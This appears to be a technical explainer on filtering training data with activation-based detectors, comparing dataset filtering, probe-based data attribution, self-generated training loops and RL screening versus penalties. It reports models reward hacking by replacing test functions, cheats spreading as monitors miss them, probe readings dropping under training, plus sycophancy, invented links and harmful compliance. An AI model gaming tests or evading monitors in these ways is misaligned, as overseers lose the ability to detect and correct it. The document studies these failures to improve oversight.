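Gradient routing lets a flagged example train only the weights that the developer will delete. A simpler option is to drop the example. The effect on the detector depends mostly on where the examples come from. Filtering a fixed dataset before training does not reward the model for changing its activations. But if the model writes the examples itself, as in reinforcement learning, dropping the flagged ones can make undetected misbehaviour more common.

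### Filtering a fixed dataset

Before training starts, the developer runs every text through a fixed model, reads the activations and gives text i a weight k_i, which is 1 if the text stays and 0 if it goes. Training then follows the gradient

Σ k_i ∇L_i

where L_i is the loss on text i. The weights k_i are constants. The same texts stay in the dataset whatever happens to the model's activations later, so no update favours a lower reading.

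Choosing examples with a detector puts less pressure on it than a reward from a frozen copy does, because the model writes none of the texts in the filtered dataset. With the reward, the model can still fool the frozen copy through what it writes.

The detector's mistakes still affect what the model learns. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 of the 1,000 examples in a dataset are bad, and that the detector flags 90% of the bad examples and 5% of the good ones.

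| | Good | Bad | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Removed | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| Kept | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |

The detector missed all ten of the bad examples that remain, so running it again on the kept data would flag none of them. They probably have something in common. For example, if 88 of the bad examples are plainly worded and 12 are vague, and the detector catches 86 of the plain ones and 4 of the vague ones, then eight of the ten that remain are vague.

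If the trained model misbehaves in the same proportions, the detector will catch about 46% of its bad answers instead of 90%, even if training hasn't changed how the model encodes any text. The detector's old error rate therefore no longer applies. The developer is still better off, because if bad answers are as common in the model's output as in its training data, undetected ones fall from 1% of all answers to about 0.6%.

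Filtering also doesn't prevent ordinary drift, since the model still trains on the rest of the data. The choice of data can also affect how readable a behaviour is. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers planted the same behaviour in models using training data from two generation procedures. The models trained on the regenerated data were consistently harder to interpret with two standard tools, although the size of the difference varied widely.

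### Tracing a harmful behaviour to its training data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used activations to find the cause of a problem that had arisen by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Its developers had published versions from before and after preference training. The later version complied with some harmful requests that the earlier one refused, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, the earlier version complied 0% of the time and the later one 95%.

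They collected 150 prompts that showed this difference and ran both versions' answers through the earlier version. For each prompt, they subtracted the refusal's average activation from the harmful answer's, and they used the mean of the 150 results as their probe. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the training data, they then subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the accepted answer's, and they ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the result and the probe. A high similarity suggests that the pair teaches the harmful change.

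Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training from the same starting point. Harmful answers to 120 other prompts fell by 63%. Scoring the data cost about $30 once they had built the probe, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language model that rated toxicity. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by either alternative reduced harmful answers less, although both did better than the probe when the smallest number of pairs was removed.

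Many of the highest-ranked pairs seemed to have their labels reversed, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. Swapping the labels instead of removing the pairs cut the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Swapping labels goes beyond selection, because the probe then determines which answer the model is trained to prefer, as it did in Wehner and Fritz's preference training.

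Twenty language models had written the dataset, and removing every pair that contained an answer from any of four of them produced the largest reduction, 84%. This may have worked so well because dropping whole sources also removes bad examples that the probe missed.

A separate language model judged the final answers, so a broken probe can't explain these reductions. But Xiao and Aranguri apparently didn't test whether the probe still worked on the retrained models.

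The method also involves some feedback, because its probe comes from the answers of a model that had already gone wrong. Restarting from the earlier version discards whatever that model learned, so ways of evading the probe can't build up in the weights. They could still build up in the data if the developer keeps filtering and retraining until an evaluation finds no problems.

### Predicting what preference data teach

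Developers can also look for problems before the first training run. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder to predict what Llama-3.1-8B would learn from Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They grouped features that tend to be active together into clusters, each standing for a concept. For each pair, they measured how much more often a cluster's features were active on the preferred answer than on the rejected one. Call this difference u. Their prediction for a group of similar pairs is

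Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it)

A positive Δ means the labels in this group favour the concept more than they do elsewhere. Subtracting the outside average removes effects found across the whole dataset. For example, preferred answers may be longer and therefore activate more features of every kind.

They then trained the model and measured which concepts became more or less common in its answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes. A second version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompts, accounted for 58%. Its task was harder because many of those prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data.

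The analysis found that training on Dolci leads models to comply with some harmful requests, and tests after training confirmed it. Goodfire's companion article, *Predictive Data Debugging*, traces many of these cases to pairs in which the preferred answer goes along with a harmful request framed as fiction, such as a story about a rogue AI looking for a dealer.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted problems whose cause they knew. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data to mention goblins, and added preference pairs favouring goblins for 5% of the prompts in the preference data. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. They planted four other traits the same way, including cheerfulness and overconfidence, and compared four remedies: inoculation prompting, temporary steering, reward shaping (a penalty on the trait's activation score)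 and token filtering, which leaves out the words that express the trait.

All four made goblins much less common. Token filtering did worse than the others on the broader traits, which don't depend on particular words.

The ranking of methods depended on the problem. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best against excessive formatting, such as bold text and emojis. But a linear probe for one kind of formatting often detected formatting in general, so filtering with it reduced other kinds too. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the formatting they targeted. For harmful requests, only reward shaping raised refusals fairly consistently without also making the model refuse more harmless requests. Filtering can keep the model from learning compliance from the data, but it can't teach more refusal than the remaining data contain.

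Four narrower behaviours persisted to some degree under every method. After training on Dolci, the model flattered people who asked nonsensical physics questions, wrote questionable fan fiction, recognised which benchmark a question came from and invented links when asked about sensitive topics. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented some. The fan fiction persisted after Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching examples. They found a larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suggest that other preference pairs then amplified what the model had already learned.

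The closest they came to testing a detector was checking what happened to the model's refusal direction. They added the original refusal vector to the trained models at increasing strengths and measured how often the models refused. The vector lost much of its effect in models steered towards refusal during training, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly restored the effect. It kept more of its effect after filtering or reward shaping. This suggests that filtering left the direction largely in place, but they tested only whether the direction can cause refusals, not whether a probe can still use it to recognise them.

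### When the model writes the examples

Developers often train a model on its own best answers. They sample many answers, keep those that pass a check, fine-tune the model on them and repeat. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes several well-known training methods that follow this pattern. If a detector does the checking, there is little difference between filtering and reinforcement learning.

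Let k(y) be 1 if the detector passes the answer y and 0 if it doesn't. Fine-tuning on the answers that pass follows the average of k(y) ∇log π(y) over the sampled answers. Comparing the two formulas in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that this is the gradient of reinforcement learning with k(y) as the reward.

The match is exact only while the model is still the one that wrote the answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof that covers the later steps. Let π_ref be the model that wrote the answers and let u = π(y)/π_ref(y), which shows how much more likely an answer has become. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

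E[ u·k(y) ] ≥ E[ (1 + log u)·k(y) ]

where the averages run over answers from π_ref. The left side is the share of the current model's answers that the detector would pass. Apart from a constant, the right side is what fine-tuning on the kept answers maximises. So fine-tuning raises a lower bound on how often the model gets past the detector. The two sides are equal when u = 1, and the bound becomes looser as the model changes. Sampling new answers resets u to 1, so many short rounds come close to reinforcement learning against the detector.

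Suppose the example of the 1,000 texts continues over several rounds. In each round, the trained model writes 1,000 new texts in the proportions it has learned, and the developer filters them with the same detector, which keeps 95% of the good texts, 67% of the vague bad ones and 2% of the plain bad ones. With no other selection, bad texts keep getting rarer because good texts pass more often.

But developers also select for quality, and raters may like some of the bad texts. If raters are twice as likely to keep a bad text as a good one, the ratio of vague bad texts to good ones grows by about 40% per round (2 × 0.67/0.95). After ten rounds, vague bad texts make up about 28% of what the model writes. Plain bad texts have almost disappeared, so the detector catches only a third of the bad texts.

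Refitting the detector between rounds helps if someone first finds the vague texts and labels them. Later rounds then select for whatever the refitted detector misses. If the developer refits the detector on the new model's activations, the model's training in one round also affects which texts it is trained on in the next, so the k_i that protected the detector in a single round of filtering now change between rounds.

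### Screening compared with a penalty

Screening applies this kind of selection at every step of reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares screening with a penalty. The model, Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that tested its solutions. An answer received a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The penalty subtracted 3.0 from the reward for answers that a monitor flagged. Screening left those answers out of both the update and the group average that the other answers were compared with.

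Suppose 16 answers to one problem include eight flagged cheats, two cheats the monitor missed, one correct solution and five honest failures. The table shows how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

| Answer | Number | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cheat | 8 | −0.56 | no update |
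| Missed cheat | 2 | +2.44 | +1.88 |
| Correct solution | 1 | +2.44 | +1.88 |
| Honest failure | 5 | −0.56 | −1.13 |

Penalizing the cheats a detector flags and screening them out of the training data both encourage missed cheats as strongly as correct solutions. Only the penalty discourages the flagged cheats.

Wong and colleagues used four kinds of monitor and did three training runs for each setting. Without a monitor, the trained model cheated on 79% of test problems.

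- **Perfect labels:** the model cheated on about 0% of problems with a penalty and 0.9% with screening.
- **Perfect labels with random errors added:** the penalty again prevented more cheating than screening, but harmed coding ability more. With 90% accuracy, one of the three penalised runs learned to cheat, and the average rate was 15%.
- **A linear probe:** none of the penalised runs learned to cheat, but one screened run did.
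- **A language model as judge:** the penalty gave some protection, while two of the three screened runs learned to cheat.

Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screened runs and one penalised run. At equal monitor accuracy, coding performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties.

In the screened run where the probe failed, its accuracy fell and it began to flag more than half of the answers. A growing share of the few answers left in each update were cheats the probe had missed, and cheating spread within a few steps. Across all the runs where the model learned to cheat, monitor accuracy fell by an average of about 16 points between the start and end of training. There were too few runs to show whether evasion caused this drop.

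### The larger follow-up

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by the same three researchers, repeats the comparison with ten runs per setting. This time the model learned to cheat in most runs with a probe penalty. The new probe was probably weaker for this purpose because it was trained on unrelated examples of deception, whereas Wong and colleagues fitted the first study's probe on cheats from similar programming problems.

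The follow-up separates two kinds of evasion. In the first, the model writes cheats that the probe would have missed even before training. In the second, the same text gets a lower probe score after training. The follow-up measures this by running identical text through the trained and original models and subtracting the original model's score from the trained model's, so a negative difference indicates the second kind. In the penalised runs, cheating first spread through text that the probe missed, and the scores for identical text fell only later.

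| Use of the probe | Average change in score for the same text | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, probe fitted on unrelated deception | −0.24 | most runs |
| Penalty, probe fitted on cheats from earlier copies of the same runs | 0.00 | none |
| Penalty, same probe, new runs | −0.32 | suppressed |
| Screening | none | continued |

Scores range from 0 to 1, so these are large changes. They also qualify the argument that a reward doesn't push a model to encode the same answer differently. Although no gradient passed through the probe, the readings fell at the monitored layer and a nearby one, but not at a much earlier layer or two later ones. This pattern is hard to explain as ordinary drift. The change was probably indirect, since weight updates that make low-scoring answers more likely may also lower the probe's score on other answers.

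Screening may avoid this because a screened update never compares flagged answers with unflagged ones. Screening leaves the probe's readings intact but doesn't stop the model from learning cheats that the probe misses. It offered no advantage when the judge was a language model.

Even when screening used perfect labels and removed every cheat from the updates, four of ten runs learned to cheat. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as a cheat only if it replaced the test function and also failed the real tests. Correct solutions that replaced the function stayed in training, so the model kept learning to replace it. A penalty would have discouraged the full cheats directly.

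The distribution of a monitor's errors also mattered more than their number. Artificial monitors with random errors prevented cheating as well as or better than real probes and judges of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. With a penalty and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns about 1.25. A real monitor with the same initial accuracy can still miss almost every cheat of one kind.

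Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also changed the probe's readings more. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, but the probe initially wrongly flagged about 60% of its answers. Training gradually removed these false alarms by lowering the probe's scores. When Wong and colleagues later tested the probe on stored cheats, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%, a decline that a developer looking only at the model's answers would have missed.

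They then tried screening in two other settings, combined with more sensitive probes and easier training problems. In the first, a medical chatbot earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The combination reduced such agreement by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the partial credit, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. This required a very sensitive probe, which in tests before training flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers but also 48% of the others.

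In the second setting, the model wrote short biographies and received a higher reward for including more facts, which encouraged it to invent them. Screening with a probe reduced hallucination by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinated biographies in earlier tests, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the problem spread during training. A penalty from a stronger language-model judge eliminated the behaviour.
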